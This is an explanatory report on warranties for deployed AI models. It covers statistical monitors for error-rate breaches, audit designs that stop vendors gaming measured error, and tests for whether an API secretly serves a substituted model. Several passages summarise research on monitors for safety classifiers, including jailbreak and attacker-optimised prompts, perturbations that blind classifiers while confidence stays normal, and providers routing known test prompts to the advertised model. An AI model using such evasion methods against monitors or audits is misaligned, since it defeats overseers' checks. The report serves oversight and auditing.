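The invoice vendor counts errors in a monthly audit and pays if there are 16 or more. Under this simple rule, a model with a true error rate of 2% has a 44% chance of triggering at least one undeserved payout in a year. A fairer rule would pay only on strong evidence that the error rate has passed 3%. It would also let either side check the evidence at any time, since a buyer who suspects a problem won't want to wait for the end of the quarter.

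### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the true error rate is 3%, the highest the warranty allows. Each week an auditor labels 125 new invoices and applies an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

The auditor could instead test all the invoices labelled so far at each check. Successive tests then share most of their data, which lowers the chance of a false alarm within a year, but only to roughly a quarter. That chance keeps rising as long as the checks continue, and if the error rate stays at exactly 3%, a false alarm is certain eventually. This is because the 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test with a sample size fixed in advance.

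In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) used simulated data to show that repeated checks can push the error rate above the permitted level. They recalculated a standard lower limit on an average as up to 1,000 cases came in. The limit was meant to be wrong at most 10% of the time, but the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. They also tried dividing the permitted error among the checks, as a vendor can do with a series of updates. This is valid, but it doesn't account for the overlap between the checks, so it needs more evidence than necessary to raise an alarm.

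### Betting against the warranty

An e-process, the kind of running score used in certified adaptive refresh, avoids the problem. For the invoice warranty, the auditor starts with a notional sum of 1 and bets on errors. Each labelled invoice multiplies the sum by

1 + λ(x − 0.03)

where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct reading. The stake λ, again fixed before each result, can be anything from 0 to about 33.

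As before, the sum does not grow on average if the model's error rate stays within the warranted 3%. The auditor raises an alarm when the sum reaches 20, and the chance that this ever happens to a model that stays within 3% is at most 1 in 20, or 5%. If the chance were higher, a gambler could start with 1, stop on reaching 20 and end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a game that is fair or unfavourable to the gambler.

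Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, prove that the guarantee holds for any loss between 0 and 1, however often anyone checks the results. It requires no assumption about how the data shift, but the labelled cases must represent current use, which a random audit sample ensures.

For a model with a true error rate of 2%, the protection is much stronger. With a stake of about 1, the chance that the alarm ever sounds is below 0.3%.

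### How long the proof takes

The best stake depends on the error rate that the auditor expects to find. If the rate has risen to q, the sum grows fastest with

λ = (q − 0.03) / (0.03 × 0.97)

For q = 6%, the stake is 1.03, so each error doubles the sum and each correct reading reduces it by about 3%. The logarithm of the sum then grows on average by

0.06 × ln 2 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.97) ≈ 0.012

per invoice. The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3, so the auditor needs about 250 labelled invoices on average. The true figure is slightly higher, because the last error usually carries the sum past 20. At 500 invoices a month, this takes a little over two weeks.

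If the error rate rises to 4%, the auditor needs about 1,900 invoices, or nearly four months of audits. The excess over the limit is a third as large as before, but evidence accumulates about eight times more slowly. At 3.2%, the error rate in the earlier fraud example, the auditor would need about 45,000 invoices, or more than seven years of audits. The original monthly rule would trigger a payment in about half of months at 3.2%, but it would also do so in about 43% of months at exactly 3%.

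Nobody knows the new error rate in advance. An auditor who bets on 6% when the true rate is 4% loses money on average and may never raise an alarm. Betting on 4% when the true rate is 6% raises the number of invoices needed from about 250 to 400. The auditor can instead split the starting sum equally between the two bets and add up the results, which requires at most about 310 invoices at 6% and 2,400 at 4%. Timans and colleagues adjust the stake after every case, using the average and variation of past losses. This is valid because each stake depends only on earlier cases.

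A long period of good performance is a bigger problem. Suppose the model has a 2% error rate for a year, while the auditor labels 6,000 invoices and keeps betting on 6%. The sum shrinks to about 10⁻⁴⁴. If the error rate then jumps to 6%, the auditor has to win all of that back and needs about 8,700 more invoices, or over 17 months. Timans and colleagues show that the delay is generally longer when the shift comes later. They shorten it by using only recent cases, but report that a short window makes false alarms more likely.

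The auditor can keep the 5% guarantee for a one-year warranty by dividing the starting sum into twelve equal parts and beginning to bet with one part each month. Each part must grow 240-fold to reach 20 on its own. If the error rate rises to 6% at the start of any month, the part that starts that month grows this much in about 450 invoices, which is less than a month's audit.

Timans and colleagues tested their method with a 10% error limit and a 10% chance of a false alarm. In one experiment, a model trained on eleven years of satellite images predicted sets of possible land uses for images from the next five years. Comparing the running error rate with the limit raised alarms too early for some settings. The e-process had the shortest delays among the methods that controlled false alarms.

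### Who has to prove what?

The e-process above starts from the hypothesis that the vendor is keeping its promise, and the buyer has to refute it. A contract could also start from the opposite hypothesis, that the error rate is above 3%, and require the vendor to refute that. The auditor would then multiply the sum by

1 + λ(0.03 − x)

so that correct readings increase it and errors reduce it. When the sum reaches 20, the vendor has shown with 95% confidence that its model complies.

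Who pays can depend on whether the buyer must prove a breach or the vendor must prove compliance. If the true error rate is 2%, the vendor needs about 1,540 labelled invoices on average to prove compliance. At 2.5%, it needs about 6,600, which takes more than a year of audits, even though it is keeping its promise. At 3.2%, neither side can prove its case within a normal contract, so the vendor pays only if it has the burden of proof.

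Timans and colleagues point out that proof of compliance also remains valid only if the data stay the same. If a vendor proves compliance in March, that proof may not hold in June, when the buyer may have new suppliers. The contract would therefore have to require new proof in every period. At 500 invoices a month, the vendor would often fail to prove compliance within a quarter, even for a model with a 2% error rate.

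According to One80's summary, Armilla's terms place the burden of proof on the buyer, who must supply the data needed to reproduce the results. Shifting the burden to the vendor makes more sense where an undetected breach would be dangerous, but the vendor would need a much better model or a much larger audit to show that the error rate was within the warranted limit.

### The current error rate or the average

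The warranty can also cover either the current error rate or the average since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas, who introduced this kind of risk tracking, use the average. They compute an upper limit on the error rate from the original test and a lower limit on the average error rate in use. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than an agreed tolerance. The chance of a false alarm stays at or below a chosen level, however often the monitor runs. For a warranty, the parties can replace the upper limit from the test with a fixed limit such as 3%. The method also works if labels arrive late or in batches.

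A cumulative average rises slowly when errors increase after a good start. Suppose the error rate is 2% for 6,000 labelled invoices and then 6%. The average reaches 3% only after another 2,000 invoices, and the auditor needs still more to prove that it has passed 3%. This delay is appropriate if the warranty covers the yearly average, but not if it covers each month. An e-process that tests whether the error rate has ever exceeded 3% doesn't suit a yearly warranty, because it could raise an alarm over one bad month while the yearly average is still within the limit.

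### Harmless and harmful shifts

Risk tracking responds only to changes that affect accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to read handwritten digits, then gave it distorted images and watched for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed the model, though to a person this seems the least serious of the distortions. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs and watched for a five-point loss of coverage. Only the thickest of three levels consistently caused one.

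Many monitors look for any change in the data instead. The classic example is the conformal test martingale, developed by Vovk and others. It gives each new case a score, such as the size of the model's error, and ranks it among all the cases seen so far. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets that the ranks will lean towards one end, and a large sum is evidence that something has changed. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for a gambler's running total in a fair game.)

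With this approach, a lasting change becomes harder to detect over time because new cases join the reference data. Suppose the monitor starts with 100 normal invoices and all later ones get higher scores. The first new invoice ranks above all 100. After 100 new invoices, half the reference data come from the changed source, so a typical new invoice is only about a quarter of the way down from the top. After 900, it is almost in the middle and no longer looks unusual. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that early shifts are especially hard to detect for this reason.

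Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same in simulations. When the shift was present from the first case, the martingale never detected it. When 100 normal cases came first, it detected the shift in only a small fraction of runs, although accuracy had dropped by more than 10%. It also behaved similarly under slow harmless and slow harmful drift.

### Adapting before raising an alarm

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to keep the speed of conformal martingales while avoiding alarms over harmless shifts. The system runs two monitors, one of which tracks only the inputs. When that monitor detects a change, the system stops adding new cases to the reference set and reweights the existing ones to match the new mix of inputs, as in the correction for covariate shift. The main monitor then ranks each new labelled case among the reweighted ones. If reweighting accounts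 for the change, the ranks stay evenly spread and the main monitor raises no alarm.

In one test, a model predicted medical spending, and the mix of people changed after 500 cases. The change was harmless, since the model's prediction ranges contained the true value more often than before, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH adapted to the change and raised no alarm, and its narrower ranges still met the 90% target.

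Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly WATCH and risk tracking detected harmful changes in the relation between inputs and answers on three data sets. With a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm allowed for each method, WATCH needed 116, 190 and 173 labelled cases on average, while risk tracking needed 537, 603 and 803. They also compared versions that restart continually and guarantee only a long average time between false alarms, here 20,000 cases. Most of the difference disappeared in these versions, with WATCH needing 102, 156 and 143 cases and risk tracking 111, 154 and 193.

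WATCH also helps to explain an alarm. If both the main monitor and the input monitor react, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main monitor reacts, concept shift is more likely. This distinction could be useful where a warranty excludes inputs unlike the test data, although the inputs may have changed even if the input monitor doesn't react.

A WATCH alarm means that the relation between inputs and answers has changed or that the estimated weights are wrong, but it doesn't establish that the error rate is above 3%. A model whose error rate rises from 1% to 2% could set off the alarm while still within the warranted limit. The first versions of the paper also omitted an assumption the theory needs, namely that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that the experiments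 are unaffected.

### A few labels and many predictions

Labels are the main expense in risk tracking, and an automatic checker can reduce the number needed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to judge many unlabelled cases, then corrects that model's bias with a small number of true labels.

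Suppose the auditor labels 500 invoices and finds 20 errors, or 4%. The second model flags 15 errors in the same 500, or 3%, which is one percentage point too low. It also flags errors in 4.2% of 7,500 other invoices. Adding the missing percentage point gives a corrected estimate of 5.2%.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, but a poor model adds little information. If the second model catches 80% of the errors and 80% of the errors it reports are real, the 500 labels become about as informative as 1,200. If both figures are 50%, the labels are only about as informative as 640. The method can also adjust the weight it gives the second model, provided that the weight is based on earlier data.

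Zhang and colleagues prove that the false-alarm guarantee holds whatever the quality of the second model. They tested the method on an image classifier while gradually adding noise to the pictures, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures per step. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for risk tracking with the labels alone. The experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so the alarm would come later under a warranty with a 5% limit.

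They also monitored a small language model that answered questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. Better checkers shortened the delay. The alarm came at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the checker, and at step 509 with a much smaller checker.

These gains are useful but modest, because the single true label at each step still limits how fast the evidence can grow. The image experiment also included a method that uses no true labels, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* by Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues. It raised no alarm during the test. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about the automatic labels' accuracy, which nobody can check without true labels.

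### Fixed reference data

A monitor that needs no labels can use any score the model produces by itself, such as its confidence. Conditional conformal martingales, which Shaer and co-authors introduced in 2026, compare each new score with a fixed reference set, so later cases cannot contaminate it. But a fixed set may be slightly unrepresentative by chance. If its scores are a little too low, normal new cases will keep ranking slightly high, and the martingale could grow as if the data had shifted when they had not.

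The method therefore charges a tax on every bet. If p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, a bet of size η multiplies the sum by

1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε)

where ε is the possible error in the reference set and κ is a constant that keeps the sum from going below zero. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.043. The average value of p must then move at least 4.3 percentage points away from 50% before any fixed bet can profit. If the alarm itself has a 5% false-alarm limit, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%, because the reference set could be worse than the tax allows for. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* also keeps the reference set fixed, but calculates exactly how likely each new rank is, given the earlier ones.

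*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses the slow response after a long quiet period. Its method sets aside part of the starting sum for a fresh bettor at every step, much like the twelve monthly parts in the invoice example, so the bettor that starts just after the shift has lost nothing during the quiet period. The method was tested on a photograph classifier that received 8,000 clean images followed by heavily distorted ones, with the uncertainty of its predictions as the score. With 1,000 reference images, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the original method.

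Liu and colleagues also prove that if a monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm must stay within a fixed limit, its delay in detecting a shift must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift. A warranty with a fixed end date can keep this delay from growing without limit by guaranteeing the false-alarm rate only until that date.

### Monitoring without labels

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a simpler monitor on four models that detect harmful prompts. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference sample and raises an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold set on normal traffic.

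Each of the 800 test runs began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source. These included rephrased harmful requests, known attempts to bypass safety rules, and prompts with endings that an attacker had optimised. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none in a matching run without a change. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor never missed a shift completely, and the other 13.2% of runs failed because it raised an alarm before the change or in the matching run.

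False-alarm rates on 500 harmless prompts ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the model. These figures may be too low, because Leong set the thresholds with some of the same prompts. When one model received more realistic traffic, a mixture of harmless material that included computer code and creative writing, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The threshold also has no guarantee over a longer period.

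The test also made the change easier to detect, because the traffic switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where the share of changed prompts stayed constant, that share had to be at least 20% for the monitor to detect the change in 80% of runs. Methods that add up small deviations over time detected a change in 4% of prompts, but took more than 900 prompts to do so.

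After an alarm, Leong tried to restore 90% coverage by reweighting the calibration cases. This hardly worked for three of the four models. The method that estimates the weights separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect. Reducing the models' internal representations to 32 numbers per prompt solved this for the two models Leong tried it on. Coverage of real attempts to bypass safety rules rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

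Those gains of 33 and 20.5 percentage points may overstate the improvement, because Leong didn't measure the size of the answer sets, and a set that contains both "harmful" and "harmless" always contains the correct answer. The reduced representations remain untested on the other types of shift.

Scores can also stay normal while accuracy falls sharply. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues made tiny changes to the internal representations that safety classifiers read. The classifiers' ability to separate harmful from harmless cases fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, but their average confidence fell by only 14%. Concept shift may not change the scores at all. Conversely, one of Lee's supply-chain models set off alarms without losing coverage.

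A language model's monitor can use another model's verdict on each answer as its signal. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple threshold on such verdicts was competitive with more advanced sequential tests on maths problems and attempts to provoke unsafe output. They set the threshold with risk control, so calibration still requires cases with known outcomes.

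### Which alarms could trigger a payout?

A contractual trigger has to measure what the vendor promised, and its false-alarm rate has to hold for the whole contract. The delays below come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it watches | True labels needed in use | What an alarm shows | False-alarm guarantee | Delay | Role in a warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
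| E-process with a fixed limit (Timans and colleagues) | Errors in current use | For every case it counts | The error rate has exceeded the limit | At all times | Invoice example: about 250 cases at 6%, 1,900 at 4% | Trigger |
| Risk tracking (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Average error rate since the start | For every case it counts, possibly late | The average has exceeded the limit | At all times | 537 to 803 cases in the WATCH tests | Trigger for a promise about an average |
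| Prediction-powered monitoring (Zhang and colleagues) | The same average, with help from a second model | For a small share of cases | The average has exceeded the limit | At all times | 160 steps after the breach, against 200 with labels alone | Trigger for a promise about an average |
| WATCH (Prinster and colleagues) | Ranks of labelled cases after reweighting | For every case it ranks | Concept shift, or a change that reweighting cannot correct | At all times, if the weights are right | 116 to 190 cases | Early warning and diagnosis |
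| Conditional conformal martingale (Liu and colleagues) | Model scores against fixed reference data | None | The scores have changed | At all times, with an allowance for the reference data | 51 images | Early warning |
| Sliding window (Leong) | The latest 100 or 200 scores | None | The scores have changed | None; 2% to 9.5% measured | About 40 prompts | Early warning |

The e-process with a fixed limit is the best trigger for the invoice warranty, because it tests the 3% promise directly and either side can recalculate it from the audit results. Prediction-powered monitoring would suit a yearly average if labels are expensive, though the contract would have to name the second model.

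The label-free monitors can still shorten the wait for proof. The contract could require the auditor to label 2,000 random invoices a month, instead of 500, once a monitor gives an early warning. An error rate of 4% would then take about one month to prove instead of nearly four. The e-process stays valid because it doesn't require the number of cases to be fixed in advance. A yearly average would need an adjustment so that the extra invoices don't give the suspicious months too much weight.

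## Who measures the error rate, and how can gaming be prevented?

The triggers in the previous section need labelled cases drawn at random from current use. If the vendor picks the cases, the calculation can still be run, but its statistical guarantee no longer holds. Suppose an invoice reader misreads 600 of a buyer's 10,000 invoices in a month, twice the warranted 3%. The vendor gives the auditor the 500 invoices with the model's highest confidence scores, and only five of them were misread. In the version of the e-process where the vendor has to prove compliance, with a stake suited to a 2% error rate, the sum grows from 1 to about 21. The threshold for 95% confidence is 20, so the vendor passes the test for an error rate within 3% even though the actual rate is 6%.

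### Meeting the warranty on paper

A vendor has several other ways to lower the measured error rate without improving the model. The table illustrates them with a model that misreads 400 of 10,000 invoices, or 4%. A proper audit of 500 invoices would find about 20 errors, and the warranty pays out at 16 or more.

| What the vendor does | Effect on the measured error rate | Contract term that prevents it |
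|---|---|---|
| Abstains on hard cases | Referring 2,000 invoices to a clerk, including 250 of the 400 misread ones, lowers it to 1.9% | A minimum share of invoices that the reader must answer |
| Redefines errors | If misspelt supplier names stop counting and make up 40% of errors, it falls to 2.4% | Written labelling rules with examples, fixed before the period starts |
| Leaves cases out of the log | Omitting 150 misread invoices lowers it to 2.5% | A check of the log against the buyer's own records, with each missing invoice counted as an error |
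| Treats audited cases differently | If a clerk corrects the 500 audited invoices first, it falls to about zero | A random draw after the model has given its answers |
| Contests labels | Overturning five of the 20 errors lowers it to exactly 3%, so nothing is due | Blind labelling and a neutral adjudicator |

An audit with these protections could work as follows:

1. The model's answers go into a log as it gives them. Each night the vendor sends the auditor a fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry.
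2. After the month ends, the auditor picks 500 entries using a random number that neither side could have known earlier, such as the result of a public lottery.
3. Two people label each invoice without seeing the model's answer or each other's.
4. If their labels differ, an adjudicator whom both sides have accepted decides, also without seeing the model's answer.
5. The auditor compares the final labels with the logged answers.

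Michael Berger, who heads the AI insurance team at the reinsurer Munich Re, describes a similar precaution in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*. The AI provider locks the model's predictions and gets access to the correct answers.

Labellers need to be blind to the model's answer because people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. If they let a third of the wrong readings pass, a true error rate of 4% appears as 2.7%. If they instead mark 1% of correct readings as errors, a true error rate of 2% appears as 2.98%, and the vendor has to pay in about 42% of months.

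Using a second labeller only when the first one disagrees with the model would be cheaper, but that check can only remove errors from the count. An appeals process has the same flaw if the vendor chooses which labels to contest. To avoid this, the adjudicator can review a mix of contested errors and randomly chosen readings marked correct, without knowing which are which.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

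Sometimes the auditor can't find the right answer. Suppose 20 of the 500 invoices are illegible and the model misread 12 of the others. The error rate in the sample is 2.4% if the model read all 20 correctly and 6.4% if it misread them all. The contract has to specify how to count these cases, because the choice can determine whether the vendor pays.

The gap is wider when the model's decision determines which outcomes people see. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict who will repay. It approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and rejects the other 200. Of the 800 approved, 40 default, but nobody learns whether the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid. The model's error rate is 4% if none of the 200 would have repaid and 24% if all of them would have. Without further assumptions, the data on approved loans can't narrow this range.

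The parties could limit the warranty to approved loans, but the vendor could then improve its figure by making the model reject more people, so the lender would also need a minimum approval rate. Alternatively, the lender could approve a random tenth of the 200 applicants whom the model rejects. If 12 of those 20 repay, about 120 of the 200 rejections were probably mistakes, and the overall error rate is about 16%. With only 20 such loans, the 95% range is roughly 11% to 20%, and the lender has taken on eight defaults to get this estimate. A bank that blocks suspicious payments has the same problem. It could let a random share of the small ones through, or ask customers whether they had made the blocked payments.

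### Errors that appear after the warranty ends

Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-year loans will eventually default, but only 20 of them in the first year. If a warranty closes after one year and the other 980 loans are counted as good, the measured error rate is 2% instead of 5%. Counting only the loans whose outcome is known by then would give an error rate of 100%, because a default is visible at once while full repayment takes two years.

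The contract can avoid both mistakes by covering decisions made during the warranty period, whenever the outcome arrives, and by settling each month's loans together once all their outcomes are known. The vendor might have gone out of business by then, so the buyer may want the warranty backed by a deposit or an insurer. The parties could also agree on a provisional payment based on when past defaults occurred. If 40% of past defaults happened in the first year of the loan, 20 first-year defaults suggest 50 in total. That estimate would be too high if a recession had made borrowers default earlier than usual.

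### Language models as labellers

A language model can judge thousands of answers for the cost of a few human labels, but its systematic mistakes don't average out. Suppose a judge misses half of all wrong answers and flags 1% of the right ones. If the true error rate is 4%, the measured rate is 2% + 0.96% = 2.96%, so a model that breaches a 3% warranty appears to meet it. Judging ten times as many answers would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. The disagreement between the five citation checkers that Goo and colleagues compared shows that large biases do occur.

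Prediction-powered monitoring corrects for this bias by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a small random sample. Suppose people label 500 of 10,000 answers and the judge labels all 10,000. With the judge described above, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 620 human labels. If the method gives the judge's labels a weight of about 0.6 instead of 1, the estimate is about as precise as one from 720.

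Zhang and colleagues set that weight from past data. In their 2026 experiment with a question-answering model, this made the alarm come 21 steps earlier on average with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 11 steps earlier with GPT-4.1. The measured false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target. They also let an image classifier provide its own substitute labels, with its confidence as part of the loss. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 using true labels alone. A model's own labels can therefore help, as long as true labels are used to correct them.

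The human-labelled sample must be recent, particularly if the vendor knows which judge the contract specifies. Suppose the vendor adjusts its model until the judge misses three quarters of the errors instead of half. The error rate measured by the judge is now 1.96%. Adding the correction of 1.04 percentage points estimated before the change gives 3.0%, but the true error rate is still 4%. Human labels from the current month would reveal the increase in the judge's bias.

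### Is the certified model the one in use?

A random audit measures errors in use, whichever model makes them. But a test done before the sale is evidence only about the model tested, and the vendor's API provider may be running a different one. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, in documents they could edit themselves. The paper also tested language models as venture investors. When one model was tested again under the same name a year later, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about a fifth smaller.

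*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares an API's text with text from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and measures similarity by counting how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If the API runs the same model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's answers as much as they resemble each other. To check whether a difference could be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference each time.

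At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median probability of 77% of detecting changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. A difference does not prove that the error rate has risen, so the test can support an investigation but should not trigger a payout.

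A provider can also replace the model for only some requests. In simulations from *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the same kind of test did no better than chance when a compressed model answered 20% of requests. Cai and colleagues also point out that a provider could recognise known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model.

Honest providers also complicate audits, because they choose different sampling settings and rarely document them. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies allows for this by scoring how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, adjusting one temperature setting to fit the whole batch, and counting the answers that remain highly unusual. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When another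 model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it detected nothing.

This method needs only one answer per prompt, so an auditor could probably apply it to a random sample of the buyer's ordinary traffic, and the provider would have no special test prompts to recognise. But the method needs the weights of the claimed model, which the owners of closed models don't release. *KBF* (2026) instead uses the developer's official API as its reference. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and gave no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The official API can't serve as a reference if the developer itself has changed the model.

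Secure hardware provides stronger evidence. A protected area of the chip produces a signed statement of which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues measured a speed loss of about 15% with one request at a time and 3% with 64 at once. The provider has to offer this service, and the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Proving a test score without revealing the model

A vendor may not want to show its weights to an auditor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a cryptographic alternative. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the test cases and produces a proof that the results came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

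Checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the zkLLM system needs about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens. If each invoice were 2,048 tokens long, producing proofs for the original test of 1,000 invoices would take one graphics processor about nine days.

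Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because it ran on better hardware. At that rate, the 1,000 invoices would take about half a day for a model with 32 billion parameters. Sable does not yet hide the weights, but another system, FlashProve, does and takes a similar time per active parameter. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which covers production APIs, needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, 16 times as much as ordinary 16-bit weights.

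Some methods reduce the computing needed by proving only part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the whole calculation and then opens selected parts for checking. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took about 6 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method that proves a sample of a model's layers, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. Under these methods, a provider that cheats on a small part of the calculation has some chance of escaping each check.

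These proofs don't show that the labels were right, that the test cases resembled the buyer's, or that the vendor hadn't trained the model on the test cases. A vendor could prove a 1% error rate on 500 easy invoices. The auditor should therefore choose the cases at random after the vendor has committed to the weights.

### A contract that a bad vendor would refuse

Besides trying to catch substandard vendors, the buyer can offer contract terms on which those vendors expect to lose money. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses such contracts between a principal, such as a drug regulator, and an agent, such as a drug company. Only the agent knows the quality of its product, and it decides whether to pay for a test.

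In their example, a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug receives $5 million on average, so it loses $5 million by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company makes an average profit of $40 million, so many such companies will apply. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective, even though the statistical test hasn't changed.

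Bates and colleagues call a contract incentive-aligned if

E[payoff] ≤ C

for every substandard agent and every payoff on offer, where C is the agent's cost of entering. The payoff divided by C then has an average of at most 1 when the product is substandard. Statisticians call such a quantity an e-value, and the auditor's betting sum has the same property.

For the invoice reader, the vendor could stake $10,000 a month. If the auditor finds at most 15 errors in 500, the vendor gets back $17,500, a net gain of $7,500. Otherwise it loses the stake.

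| True error rate | Chance of passing | Vendor's expected monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | Gain of about $6,700 |
| 3% | 57% | Loss of about $60 |
| 4% | 15% | Loss of about $7,300 |

A vendor that knows its error rate is above 3% would refuse. But the calculation has to include everything the vendor gains from the contract. If offering the warranty also brings $5,000 a month in extra profit, a vendor at 3% would accept, and the amount it forfeits by failing would have to rise from $10,000 to about $21,500 to deter it.

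The contract can't deter a vendor that wrongly believes its model is good. Bates and colleagues show that risk-averse agents with substandard products will still refuse the contract, though some with good products may refuse it too.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the theory to contracts that the agent, here the vendor, can leave at any time. One option is for the buyer to make a payment when the evidence for the product first reaches each of several set levels. The payments, each divided by its evidence level, must add up to no more than the stake, C. For a stake of $10,000, the buyer could pay up to $25,000 when the evidence of compliance reaches 5 and up to $100,000 when it reaches 20. A substandard vendor has at most a 1 in 5 chance of the first payment and a 1 in 20 chance of the second, so it can expect at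 most $5,000 from each. A good vendor would probably collect both, so the buyer may want to offer much less than the maximum.

A contract that deters bad vendors can still reward a vendor for understating its error rate. Suppose the auditor uses the vendor's stated error rate to set the stake λ in the bet on compliance. If the true error rate is q, the expected return on one invoice is 1 + λ(0.03 − q). Any vendor with a true rate below 3% does best with the largest λ, so it would claim an error rate of zero. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) finds the same problem with a standard reward for normally distributed data and constructs payoffs that are highest on average when the agent tells the truth. This theory assumes an experiment that the principal can verify. Ramdas calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle",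 so these payoffs still need a trustworthy audit.

A client's right to leave can also encourage a provider to secretly use a cheaper model, a problem that *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) analyses. Suppose the client pays for each successful task but leaves after the first success. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it uses. In the benchmark data the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of programming tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. Reaching the first success would cost the provider about 2.8 times as much with Opus, so it would choose Sonnet.

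The proposed solution is a fixed payment that the provider loses only if an e-process shows strong evidence of poor quality. A provider that keeps its promise is unlikely to lose the payment, no matter when the client leaves. The more the contract protects the provider from losing the payment by chance, the more the client must offer to make good service worthwhile.

Berger is concerned about a different temptation, to exaggerate a model's failure in order to claim. According to Emerj, Munich Re bases the payout on how far the model's performance falls below expectations. If a contract pays $10,000 once the auditor finds 16 errors, and 15 have been found, one more disputed label is worth $10,000. If the contract instead pays $500 for each error above 15, the same label is worth $500. This makes lying less profitable, but each invented error still earns money, so the locked predictions and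 independent labels remain necessary. Someone also still has to check that a substandard vendor's expected payments exceed what it gains from offering the warranty, since otherwise the payout won't deter it.

### The buyer's incentives

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Suppose the buyer pays a clerk $5,000 a month to catch errors that would otherwise cost $8,000. If the warranty covers all losses, the buyer can dismiss the clerk, save $5,000 and pass the $8,000 loss to the warranty provider. The buyer has a financial reason to keep the clerk only if it bears more than 62.5% of the losses itself, which would make the warranty much less useful.

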